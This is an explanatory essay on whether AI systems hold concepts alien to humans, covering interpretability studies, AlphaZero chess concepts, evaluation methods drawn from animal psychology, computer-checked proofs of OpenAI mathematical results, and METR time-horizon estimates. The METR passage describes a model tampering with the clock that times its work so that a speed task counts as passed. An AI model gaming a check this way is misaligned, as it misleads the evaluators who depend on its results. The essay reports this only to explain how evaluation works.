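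### The objection to "alien intelligence"

Millière and Buckner object to calling language models an "alien intelligence". They think the phrase combines the claim that the models' behaviour is obviously intelligent with the claim that the processes behind it are fundamentally unlike ours. In their view, people use the label to avoid the hard work of finding out whether either claim is true.

They don't think behaviour alone can show that a model is intelligent, since the model may have memorised the answers in training. Like Chollet, they also want a definition of intelligence to take account of how efficiently a system learns.

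As for the second claim, researchers have altered networks' activations and found some evidence that language models represent the grammar and meaning of what they write. Millière and Buckner suggest that in certain areas the models may have learned representations and computations similar to ours. They call this speculative, because the same experiments can often support more than one interpretation. The claim that the processes are completely unlike ours is also speculative.

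Scientists used the phrase before chatbots became popular, and some hoped that machines would free science from human biases. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, may owe its success to features too complex for people to understand. Millière and Buckner find the phrase more useful in science than for language models because scientists largely agree that they want to predict nature and perhaps control it, while people don't agree on what a conversation would have to show to count as intelligent. They think we should resist applying the term to language models until someone defines it clearly and provides a sound way to compare what happens inside different models.

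Their worry about memorised answers has become less persuasive as models produce proofs that nobody had written before. But we can't tell from a new proof whether the process that produced it was anything like a mathematician's. Pierucci and colleagues partly meet the demand for a clearer term by asking about concepts that humans lack. They distinguish this from weaker senses of "alien", such as an idea that scientists were unlikely to think of but can understand once someone states it.

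## What has been found inside neural networks

Researchers can sometimes find out how a network works by examining its activations. They have done this most thoroughly for a small network that learned to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on the kind of addition people do with a clock. Seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock, because the numbers start again after 12. The network's numbers ran from 0 to 112 before starting again, so 100 + 20 was 7.

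There are 12,769 sums of this kind, and Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the rest rose to almost 100%. It couldn't have memorised answers it had never seen, so by then it had found a method.

### Adding by turning a circle

The method is easiest to follow on a clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. Adding the angles gives 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, so the hand points to 3. There is no need to subtract 12, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds numbers by laying lengths end to end.

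The network stores positions on the circle instead of angles. Two numbers fix a position: its height above the centre, which is the cosine of the angle, and its distance to the right of the centre, which is the sine. The height is −0.87 for 7 and −0.5 for 8, and the distance to the right is −0.5 for 7 and −0.87 for 8. Two formulas from school trigonometry then give the position of the sum:

- Height: (−0.87 × −0.5) − (−0.5 × −0.87) = 0
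- Distance to the right: (−0.5 × −0.5) + (−0.87 × −0.87) = 1, allowing for rounding

A point level with the centre and as far right as possible is 3 o'clock.

To choose an answer, the network in effect turns the hand back by each possible answer and checks how high it ends up. Turning back by 3 brings it exactly to the top, for a score of 1. But turning back by 2 or 4 gives 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. The network deals with this by using several circles that turn at different speeds and adding the scores. Suppose the clock had a second hand that moved 150 degrees for each hour:

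| Possible answer | Slow hand | Fast hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 or 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now scores a full point higher than the next-best answer. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five circles, and adding 1 moved their hands by 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn.

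Nobody programmed the network to use circles, so the researchers had to show that this explanation didn't fit merely by coincidence. The network's activations rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased, as expected if the numbers lie on circles. The trigonometric formulas accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variation in each of the ten quantities the network needed, two for each circle. The best evidence came from altering the network. When the researchers removed the five frequencies corresponding to the circles, its performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly.

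The explanation also helped show why the network improved so suddenly. Nanda and colleagues tracked the circles through training and found that they formed gradually, before accuracy on new sums jumped. The jump came when a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

People don't teach addition this way, but anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow the method, so the network is no longer opaque. It also fits Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that people can understand whatever method lets a network handle new cases. But the network was tiny and had only one task, and the researchers knew the right answer to every sum. They recognised the circles using the Fourier transform, a two-century-old mathematical method for breaking a pattern into regular waves. They would have found it much harder to recognise a pattern that no existing tool suited.

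Large language models also use rotation, as do small networks trained only on sums. Engels and colleagues, cited by Pierucci and colleagues, found that the models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles and use these circles in calculations. On a circle of the seven days, each day is a turn of about 51 degrees, so moving four days on from Friday is a turn of about 206 degrees, which ends at Tuesday.

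Networks may not all add in the same way, so an engineer who had worked out one would still have to check the next. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single abstract method lies behind the different networks, but it also describes earlier experiments in which changing the training settings led to a different mechanism. Some simple networks used about half as many speeds as there were numbers, which would mean 56 for Nanda and colleagues' sums. Networks of the type they studied used far fewer.

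### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, so there was less reason to expect human concepts in it than in a language model. McGrath and colleagues still found many of them in its activations (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). They mostly used probing, fitting a simple formula to predict from the activations whether a position has a particular feature. With a second method that didn't start with labelled features, they also found several patterns that people could interpret. This supports Minsky's idea that minds facing the same problem will arrive at some of the same concepts.

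In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that chess players didn't already know. They first compared a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero and kept the positions where the two preferred different moves, because those positions were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

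AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. For each position, Schut and colleagues compared the activations along the chosen continuation with those along worse continuations it had considered. They then searched for a list of multipliers, one for each unit, that would give the chosen continuation the higher score at every step. Suppose there were three units, with multipliers of 2, 0 and −1. Activations of 5, 9 and 1 would score 10 + 0 − 1 = 9, while activations of 3, 9 and 4 would score 6 + 0 − 4 = 2. A list that consistently gives the chosen continuation the higher score may capture part of the reason for the choice. The researchers preferred lists with many zeros, because a concept should leave out whatever is irrelevant. They also allowed for cases in which AlphaZero chooses a plan because it avoids something.

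*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, describes tests of this approach on concepts that already had names. For concepts about which pieces were on the board, the multipliers separated new examples correctly 99% of the time. For concepts used by Stockfish, another chess program, the figure was about 76%. Strengthening a concept's pattern inside AlphaZero also made AlphaZero's moves fit that concept better.

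Most of the new candidates were probably useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

- Teachability: they took a version of AlphaZero from earlier in its training, which agreed with the final version on the best move less than 20% of the time. They trained it on positions that illustrated a concept and tested it on new ones. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
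- Novelty: they compared AlphaZero's activations for 17,184 positions from its own games with those for as many positions from human games. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it better. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

Out of every 1,000 candidates, only 17 or 18 would survive both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

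| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster moved White's bishop straight to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the defences around Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. White can later give up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a bishop and a knight worth six together. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and two of four new ones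 afterwards.

The results are encouraging, but four people are a small sample. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did worse on two and stayed the same on three. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant. A cruder check, which counts only whether each score rose or fell, is less convincing, because if rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier by chance. The players may simply have begun looking for strange moves after seeing several strange solutions, although Schut and colleagues point out that top players do that anyway. A control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games before trying the same puzzles would have helped to separate these explanations.

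Schut and colleagues have trouble saying what the concepts are. They describe the one behind the bishop's detour as using tactical threats to exploit weaknesses for long-term ends, and they admit this description may be incomplete. But people often learn a concept from examples before they can define it, as children do with "chair". If the grandmasters did learn these concepts, then the concepts can be taught to humans, even if nobody can yet describe them well.

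The study can't show that people could learn everything AlphaZero represents, because it tested them only on concepts that passed the teachability filter. The filter removed any concept that another version of AlphaZero couldn't learn efficiently from examples. Many of the removed concepts were presumably noise, but some may have been real concepts that are hard to teach.

### Whether networks agree with one another

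Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks become more alike as they grow larger and more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea that what we see is a shadow of a deeper reality. They suggested that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. If they are right, this supports Wentworth's expectation that different minds will arrive at the same concepts.

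Researchers compare two networks by looking at which items each one treats as similar. They can't compare them unit by unit, because the twelfth unit in one has no particular connection with the twelfth unit in the other. For example, they might give a vision network 1,024 pictures and a language network the text that goes with them. For a photograph of a beagle, they find the ten pictures whose activations are most similar to the beagle's, then do the same with the beagle's text. If six of the ten texts go with six of the ten pictures, the overlap is 60%. Other measures compare the arrangement of all 1,024 items, not just the closest neighbours.

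Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger networks can look more alike than they are. The first is that wider networks produce more numbers for each picture, and with enough numbers and few enough pictures, even two unrelated networks will appear to have something in common. The second is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers allow 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to produce a good match by chance.

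Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling. They paired each picture with the wrong text many times and calculated the best match each time to see how high a score chance alone could produce. They set the new zero at the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceeded, and counted anything lower as zero. For example, if two networks score 0.4 and the new zero is set at 0.25, the corrected score is (0.4 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.2.

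They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. Before the correction, similarity in overall arrangement rose steadily with the ability of the language network, with a correlation of 0.86 on one common measure. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they found no consistent increase with size. The correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The problem had never affected that measure much, because two unrelated networks would share only about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours, however wide they were. Networks of different kinds increasingly place the same things close together, but the distances between those things do not become consistently more alike. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. Larger video networks showed the same pattern.

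*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) supports the narrower claim. Larger vision models generally agreed more with language models on fairly loose tests, but the agreement weakened as the tests required a closer match in how similar two items were. The case for a shared model of reality is therefore weaker than it looked in 2024, though much of it remains. Wentworth's argument requires networks to share categories such as "dog" and "wheel", which they could do without agreeing on exactly how similar any two items are.

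Even perfect agreement between networks wouldn't show that they agree with people. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two separately trained networks could arrive at the same distinction and humans might still have no adequate description of it. For example, two electronic noses with the same sensors might sort smells identically, but in a way that makes no sense to a perfumer.

Comparing pictures and text does provide some indirect evidence about people. A language network learns from what people write, so a vision network that groups pictures the same way is partly grouping them as people would describe them. But a distinction that nobody would think to put into words would hardly affect the result. Two networks can also place the same items close together for different reasons, just as a librarian who shelves books by subject and one who shelves them by publisher may both put the same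 two law books side by side.

### What a model can put into words

Researchers can also find out what activations mean by connecting them to the model's own words. Pierucci and colleagues describe one such method, the Jacobian Lens, developed by Gurnee and colleagues. It finds patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in the model's output. Suppose a model reads a story about a man who keeps checking his watch, and one pattern raises the chance that the model will write "late" three sentences later. That pattern probably has something to do with lateness, even if the model hasn't mentioned lateness yet.

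J-space is Gurnee and colleagues' name for the patterns that can influence the model's words in this way. They compare it to a global workspace, a term from psychology for information that many mental processes can use at once and that a person can report. J-space covers only part of the model's activity, so a complete list of its contents would not explain the rest.

Researchers may still be able to describe patterns outside J-space, even though the model never puts them into words. A cyclist can't say how she keeps her balance, but a scientist can measure how she steers into a fall and explain it in ordinary words. Even a pattern inside J-space can be hard to translate, because the word it makes more likely may only roughly match what the pattern tracks.

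Natural Language Autoencoders, which Pierucci and colleagues also describe, test how much information is lost when a network's activations are translated into words. One part of the system describes the activations in ordinary language, and another tries to rebuild them from the description alone. Similarly, a police artist's drawing will resemble the suspect only if the witness gave a good description. When the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must have contained most of the information.

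But the descriptions might have carried the information in a way that people can't read. If engineers train the two parts together, a phrase such as "a quiet harbour" could come to mean something unrelated to harbours. Lee, Cho and Kiela's agents drifted away from ordinary language in much this way. A good reconstruction is evidence of a good translation only if the description means the same thing to a person as it does to the system.

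### Searching for what people already know

Pierucci and colleagues think that much interpretability research looks for human concepts, and that finding them doesn't show that a network contains nothing else. Probing requires labelled examples, so someone has to choose the label. Network Dissection compares each unit in a vision network with a fixed list of human concepts such as objects, materials and colours. In another method, researchers describe a personality trait in ordinary English, prompt a model to show more or less of it, and compare the activations. Even when a method doesn't need labels, researchers often judge it by whether people can label the results.

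A network could organise information in an enormous number of ways, yet researchers keep finding concepts they already have. This has been compared to a question attributed to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who wondered why we see no sign of aliens in such a large universe. Perhaps networks contain few other concepts, or perhaps the methods mostly detect familiar ones.

The familiar concepts are still real discoveries. Arditi and colleagues identified a pattern linked to refusing requests. Removing it made the model refuse much less often, and adding it made the model refuse more. Such a model is using something close to the human concept of refusal, whatever else it may contain. McGrath and colleagues' results also hold up fairly well, because one of their methods found interpretable patterns without starting from labels. But neither result shows how much of a network such concepts cover.

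A familiar label can also be wrong. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, break a network's activity into many patterns, only a few of which are active at any time. People then name each pattern based on what activates it. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues in which such patterns matched interpretable features of the input but had little effect on what the network did, so a researcher relying on the names alone would have overestimated how much the network used those concepts.

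Pierucci and colleagues therefore propose starting with the network's own patterns and leaving the question of meaning until last. A candidate for an untranslatable representation would have to meet three conditions:

1. Researchers can locate it reliably, finding the same structure again with different prompts and data.
2. Changing it changes the network's behaviour in a specific and repeatable way. Random changes of the same size shouldn't have the same effect, and the result should hold on data that nobody used in the search.
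3. Attempts to describe what it represents fail or keep contradicting one another, even though the structure itself remains stable.

Their own examples show how much each condition excludes. A pattern might make it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter *a*. That would be bizarre, but it takes one sentence to describe, so it fails the third condition. They also ask what lies halfway between a model's representation of love and its representation of Gödel's theorem. A halfway point always exists, but it may not represent anything. It would count only if the model reliably returned to it and used it for something, which the counting argument can't show.

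Pierucci and colleagues describe a way to search for candidates, but they don't report that any has passed so far. Their paper catalogues possible representations with names such as "latent attractor" and "symmetroid", but all of them are hypothetical.

Meeting all three conditions would not prove a representation untranslatable either, because the third depends on who tries to describe it and for how long. One unit in Nanda and colleagues' network rises and falls 42 times as one of the numbers goes from 0 to 112. A researcher who found this wave before anyone thought to explain it with trigonometry could have located it every time, shown that removing its frequency damaged the network's answers, and asked a dozen colleagues what it meant without getting a sensible reply. The wave would have met all three conditions until someone found the explanation.

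When researchers can't describe a pattern inside a network, two further checks would make that failure more informative. They could test whether their methods recover the meaning of similarly complex patterns they already understand. They could also try to teach experts the unknown distinction through examples, as Schut and colleagues did with chess. If the experts learned to predict which new cases belonged together, they would be acquiring the concept even if none could name it. If they kept failing, but learned equally complicated distinctions from the same kind of lessons, that would be much better evidence that the concept was beyond them.

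## Whether a mind we do not understand can be evaluated

Companies release AI systems long before anyone has worked out what most of the patterns inside them represent. Until then, people have to judge these systems by what they do. Psychologists have judged animals this way for more than a century, and have both overestimated and underestimated their abilities.

### Animals that people misjudged

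In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans was famous for his arithmetic. He could also read a clock, recognise playing cards and identify the composer of a piece of music, tapping his hooves to give his answers. Mitchell retells his story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, from a talk she gave at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference. Sceptics suspected that the trainer was giving Hans the answers, but Hans could perform without him, and an official inquiry concluded that the horse's abilities were genuine.

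The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans couldn't answer if the questioner didn't know the answer, or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse was watching for slight changes of expression that told him when to stop tapping. Questioners made these changes without meaning to, and Pfungst couldn't hide his own even when he tried.

Pfungst discovered this without knowing anything about the horse's brain. He needed only a rival explanation of the tapping and a situation in which the two explanations predicted different results. Kozzy Voudouris, writing for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, applies the same reasoning to a cat that the naturalist George Romanes described in 1892. The cat opened a door by hanging from the handle, pressing the latch with a paw and pushing against the doorpost with her hind legs. She might have understood the latch, copied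 people or learned the trick by trial and error. If she understood latches, she could probably open a slightly different door. If she had learned to link the trick with the colour of the door, she might fail once it was repainted.

Research on elephants shows how a poorly designed test can lead people to underestimate an animal. In the mirror test, a researcher marks an animal's head where the animal can see the mark only in a mirror. An animal that then touches the mark on its own head probably recognises itself. Elephants failed an early version, but the mirror was small for an elephant and stood outside the bars. In 2006 Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss reported giving three elephants at the Bronx Zoo a mirror about two and a half metres square that the elephants could walk up to and touch. One of them, Happy, repeatedly touched the mark with her trunk. The other two didn't,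 but elephants often throw dust over themselves and may not care about a mark on the forehead.

Elephants had also done badly at using sticks to reach food. An elephant smells and feels for food with its trunk, and holding a stick interferes with that. In a study published in 2011, a young elephant called Kandula ignored the sticks, rolled a large cube under some hanging fruit and stood on the cube to reach it.

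Psychologists call what a creature does on a particular occasion its performance, and the ability behind it its competence. Hans performed well at arithmetic without being competent at it. Happy could recognise herself, but might have failed the test with a worse mirror. Psychologists have also disagreed about what human babies' performance shows about their competence. Jean Piaget concluded that babies under about nine months don't know that hidden objects still exist, because they don't search for a toy under a cloth. Many later psychologists think babies this young do know, but forget about the toy or can't coordinate the movements needed to get it.

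The distinction is easy to abuse, because a system's admirers can say that something kept it from showing its competence, and its critics can say that it found a trick. Either claim needs an experiment to support it. Kandula's admirers could cite the cube, which removed the supposed obstacle, and Pfungst could cite what happened when he took away the supposed trick.

### Mitchell's six principles

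Mitchell borrows the phrase "alien intelligences", to which Millière and Buckner object, but she uses it mainly to recommend a method. She thinks AI researchers should test models as psychologists test babies and animals. In Mitchell's *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* (2026) and the account of her talk, she asks researchers to do six things:

- Watch for their own habit of seeing human qualities in other things. A monkey that seems to be smiling happily is terrified.
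- Doubt every explanation, including their own, and run control experiments to test the alternatives.
- Vary the questions in ways that shouldn't matter, to see whether the ability survives.
- Be curious about how the system gets its answers.
- Separate performance from competence.
- Study the errors, and take results seriously when they go against the hypothesis.

She illustrates the second principle with a long argument about babies. In 2007 J. K. Hamlin and colleagues showed babies a wooden circle with googly eyes trying to climb a hill. A triangle pushed it up, and in another scene a square pushed it down. Almost all the babies then reached for the helpful triangle, and control experiments seemed to rule out a simple preference for upward movement.

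In 2012 another group, led by D. Scarf, noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top. They repeated the experiment with the bounce in the helping scene, the hindering scene or both. The babies tended to choose the character from the scene with the bounce, and when both scenes had one, they split evenly. Hamlin answered in 2015 that differences between Scarf's puppet show and the original might have made the circle's goal unclear. In 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

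That argument took 17 years, while a commercial AI model may be obsolete within a year. But researchers can ask the same model thousands of slightly different questions in an afternoon, if the company still lets them use it. Mitchell criticizes the culture of AI conferences, where reviewers tend to dismiss replications as lacking novelty.

She and Martha Lewis varied the questions in a test of analogies on which GPT-3 had done about as well as people. In a typical problem, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the solver has to change *pqrs* in the same way, to *pqrt*. Lewis and Mitchell gave people and models the same kind of problem with an altered alphabet. If the alphabet runs a, b, c, d, m, f, then *bcd* should become *bcm*, but someone following habit will write *bce*. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and the later GPT models they tested did substantially worse. These models are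 old now, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra, but anyone could give Astra the same kind of problem.

To learn how models reached their answers, Mitchell's group used ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles simpler than those in Chollet's original ARC test. Each puzzle depends on one basic idea, such as horizontal versus vertical. The group asked people and three models, OpenAI's o3, Claude and Gemini, to produce the right grid and state the rule behind it. When they got the grid right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. A person and a model that each solved 80 puzzles out of 100 would have equal scores, but the person would have stated the intended rule for about 72 of them and the model for about 56.

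In the other cases, the models' rules often depended on details that were supposed to be irrelevant. The models received each colour as a number, and Gemini based one rule on properties of the numbers, which people looking at coloured squares couldn't have used. A model may also have made up its stated rule after producing its answer. Mitchell's group found some evidence against this, because the rules almost always fitted the grids the models produced, even the wrong ones. Mitchell still regards such reports as only a first approximation to the mechanism.

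When given pictures instead of numbers, the same models were bad at producing grids, but they sometimes stated the intended rule and then got the size of the grid wrong. Their scores therefore understated their reasoning, just as some of their scores on the numerical version overstated it. Mitchell describes a similar result from Hu and Frank (2024), who found that some small language models gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones but did badly when asked to judge the grammar.

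Errors can be informative too. Mitchell cites a study that found GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text than on an equivalent task with a likelier answer. This makes sense for a system that learned by guessing the next word, and testers can use the pattern to decide where to look for other mistakes.

### From tests to predictions

A hospital that doesn't understand its letter-writing system can still estimate how often the system makes serious mistakes. Suppose doctors check 3,000 letters chosen at random and find none. If the true rate were one in a thousand, the chance of finding none would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so the hospital can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But this applies to future letters only if they are like the ones the doctors checked, and the calculation doesn't specify which similarities matter.

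Voudouris describes a way to predict performance in new conditions. Testers record how well a self-driving car drives on roads with different numbers of bends and on days with different amounts of fog. They then estimate its ability to handle each and predict how well it will drive on a winding road in thick fog. They can do this without examining the car's software, but they have to know that bends and fog are what make driving hard for it.

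A tester who doesn't know how a system works has to choose tests by a human sense of which cases are alike, and the system may not treat those cases alike. Several language models passed a test about a character who reads the label "chocolate" on a bag that contains popcorn, correctly answering that she would expect chocolate. In a later version the bag was transparent, so she could see the popcorn, but the models gave the same answer. In another study, extra blank spaces in the text could change a model's answers, although people would not expect blank spaces to make a story harder to follow.

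Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss the most extreme examples, in which researchers alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, but an image-labelling network mislabels it. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues concluded in 2015 that such networks had built only a "Potemkin village", a convincing front with no real concepts behind it. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues disputed this in 2019. They altered pictures until a network mistook, say, a dog for a cat, then trained a new network on these pictures with the label "cat". Nearly every label looked wrong to a person. The new network could still recognise many ordinary photographs, so the invisible changes must have contained real information about what cats look like.

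Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions. People misjudge the lengths of two lines with arrowheads on the ends, but nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a machine's absurd errors don't show that it lacks general intelligence either. They also think a machine's high score on an IQ test doesn't show that it can do anything else well.

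They are right about the errors, but a user may care more about those errors than about general intelligence. A network that misreads one altered picture in a million will misread every picture from someone who knows how to alter them, so a low average error rate does not protect against a determined fraudster. The point about high scores needs qualifying, because Zhu could predict a language model's result on one test fairly well from its average on eleven others. A high average is therefore evidence about similar tests for similar models, but much weaker evidence about a different sort of task, such as working for a month without supervision.

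### Proofs that a computer can check

People can sometimes check an answer without testing the system that produced it. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the October 2026 release of results from an unreleased model. The release contained 722 manuscripts, and fewer than half of the main results had a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

A proof-checking program tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone can see the idea behind it. Someone who trusts the program can accept a theorem from a mind she doesn't understand at all.

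She still needs someone to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, which is hard because the original is in ordinary language. Lean also lets an author leave a step unproved with the command "sorry" or add new assumptions, but a computer can search for both.

The written paper may also be wrong even though the Lean proof is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because when x is 0 the original equals 1 and the factored version equals −1. Astra used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in its Lean proof. Lean accepted this as a valid proof of a true theorem, although the written proof was still wrong.

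Bastounis and colleagues found something similar in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. One lemma in the paper, a smaller result on the way to the main one, controls a quantity using information about four extra derivatives (rates of change, rates of change of those, and so on). The closest statement in the Lean code needs five. A claim that needs more information is weaker, so the Lean code doesn't prove the lemma as the paper states it. They say only that Lean hasn't checked the paper's argument, and don't claim that the paper is wrong.

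They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program will ever stop, which no computer can solve. So no program could faithfully translate every possible text. People can still check a particular paper, and Astra itself helped with this one. When asked to look for discrepancies in the lemma, it pointed out the fifth derivative in less than four minutes, and the researchers could then confirm it by reading the code.

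According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, mathematicians struggling through the 166-page paper to find out why the result is true may have been studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

Human readers have to check the October manuscripts that have no Lean proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others. Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. But, as the example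 with x³ shows, an AI translating a manuscript into Lean might have corrected a harmless slip in the translation and left it in the manuscript.

The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs without a Lean check. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports his view along with complaints about the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee couldn't follow a manuscript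 on one of his favourite problems and said he would have rejected it at once as a journal referee.

His reaction is a reasonable judgement of the paper but weak evidence about whether the theorem is true. Journals reject unreadable proofs partly because referees can't check them without reading them, but a computer can check a Lean proof. Journals may still want a readable argument, because mathematicians use the ideas in one proof to find others.

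OpenAI has continued to produce results faster than people can absorb them. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи*, OpenAI says that on 16 October its models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain problems, and that they put the proof into Lean the next day. Ten days later it announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. OpenAI is withholding that proof while a committee of five physicists decides whether they are convinced. Hindustan Times quotes Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, as saying that the AI companies are doing only one part of the job. Nobody outside the committee can do the rest for the Yang–Mills proof while OpenAI withholds it.

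### When there is no proof checker

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) described ten research problems that required complete written arguments, and acknowledged that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". Most work outside mathematics has the same difficulty, and has no equivalent of Lean to check it. A computer can check whether a referral letter includes the patient's name and date of birth, but not whether the system was right to mark the case as urgent.

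A doctor can compare an AI system's decision with her own. If the system is clearly worse than she is, a disagreement usually means it has made a mistake. If it is sometimes better, she can't tell from the disagreement alone which of them is wrong. She might wait to see what happens to the patient, but one recovery proves little, and waiting doesn't help with a decision she has to make today. Some researchers propose letting two AI systems argue the case in front of a human judge.

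Software seems easier to evaluate because a computer can test a program automatically. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses software tasks that can be tested this way to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is how long skilled people take, so a model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

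In June 2026, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, ranged from 11.3 hours of human work (about one and a half working days) to more than 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks), depending on how METR scored cheating. METR doesn't consider these figures robust.

The gap comes from the difference between performance and competence. Suppose a model has to make a program run faster and tampers with the clock that times it. If evaluators count this as a success, they credit the model with work it didn't do, but if they count it as a failure, they may underestimate the model, which might have been able to do the work honestly. They can block the trick and run the task again, but they have to notice it first, and the model may find another. Even then, a manager who wants to know what the model could do if it tried needs a different number from one who wants to know what it will do if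 left alone, although both can be expressed in hours of human work.

### Whether a very unfamiliar system has experiences

Even a complete account of what a system can do would leave open whether it has experiences. In "Conscious Exotica", a 2016 essay in Aeon, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan charts possible minds by how humanlike they are and how much capacity for consciousness they have. He uses "conscious exotica" to mean beings that are highly conscious but hardly humanlike. Drawing on Wittgenstein, he rejects the idea that a being's experience could be so private that nothing it did would bear on whether it had any. To find out, people would have to arrange an encounter with it, or at least watch how it dealt with its own surroundings, and look for signs of purpose. This is sensible advice, but an observer could easily miss purposes very different from her own, so failing to see any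 would be poor evidence that the being had no experiences. With a chatbot, the danger is seeing experience where there may be none, because it imitates human talk about feelings. Anyone who takes that imitation as proof of experience may be making the same mistake as the people who thought the horse Clever Hans was working out answers that he was reading from their faces.

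## Whether unfamiliar cognition makes alignment harder

Clever Hans fooled people but did them little harm. An AI system that writes software or handles a hospital's records can do far more damage, so it matters whether it is trying to do what people want. Some researchers think this would be harder to ensure if the system had unfamiliar concepts, since people can only state their wishes in the concepts they have.

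### When a goal no longer fits the world

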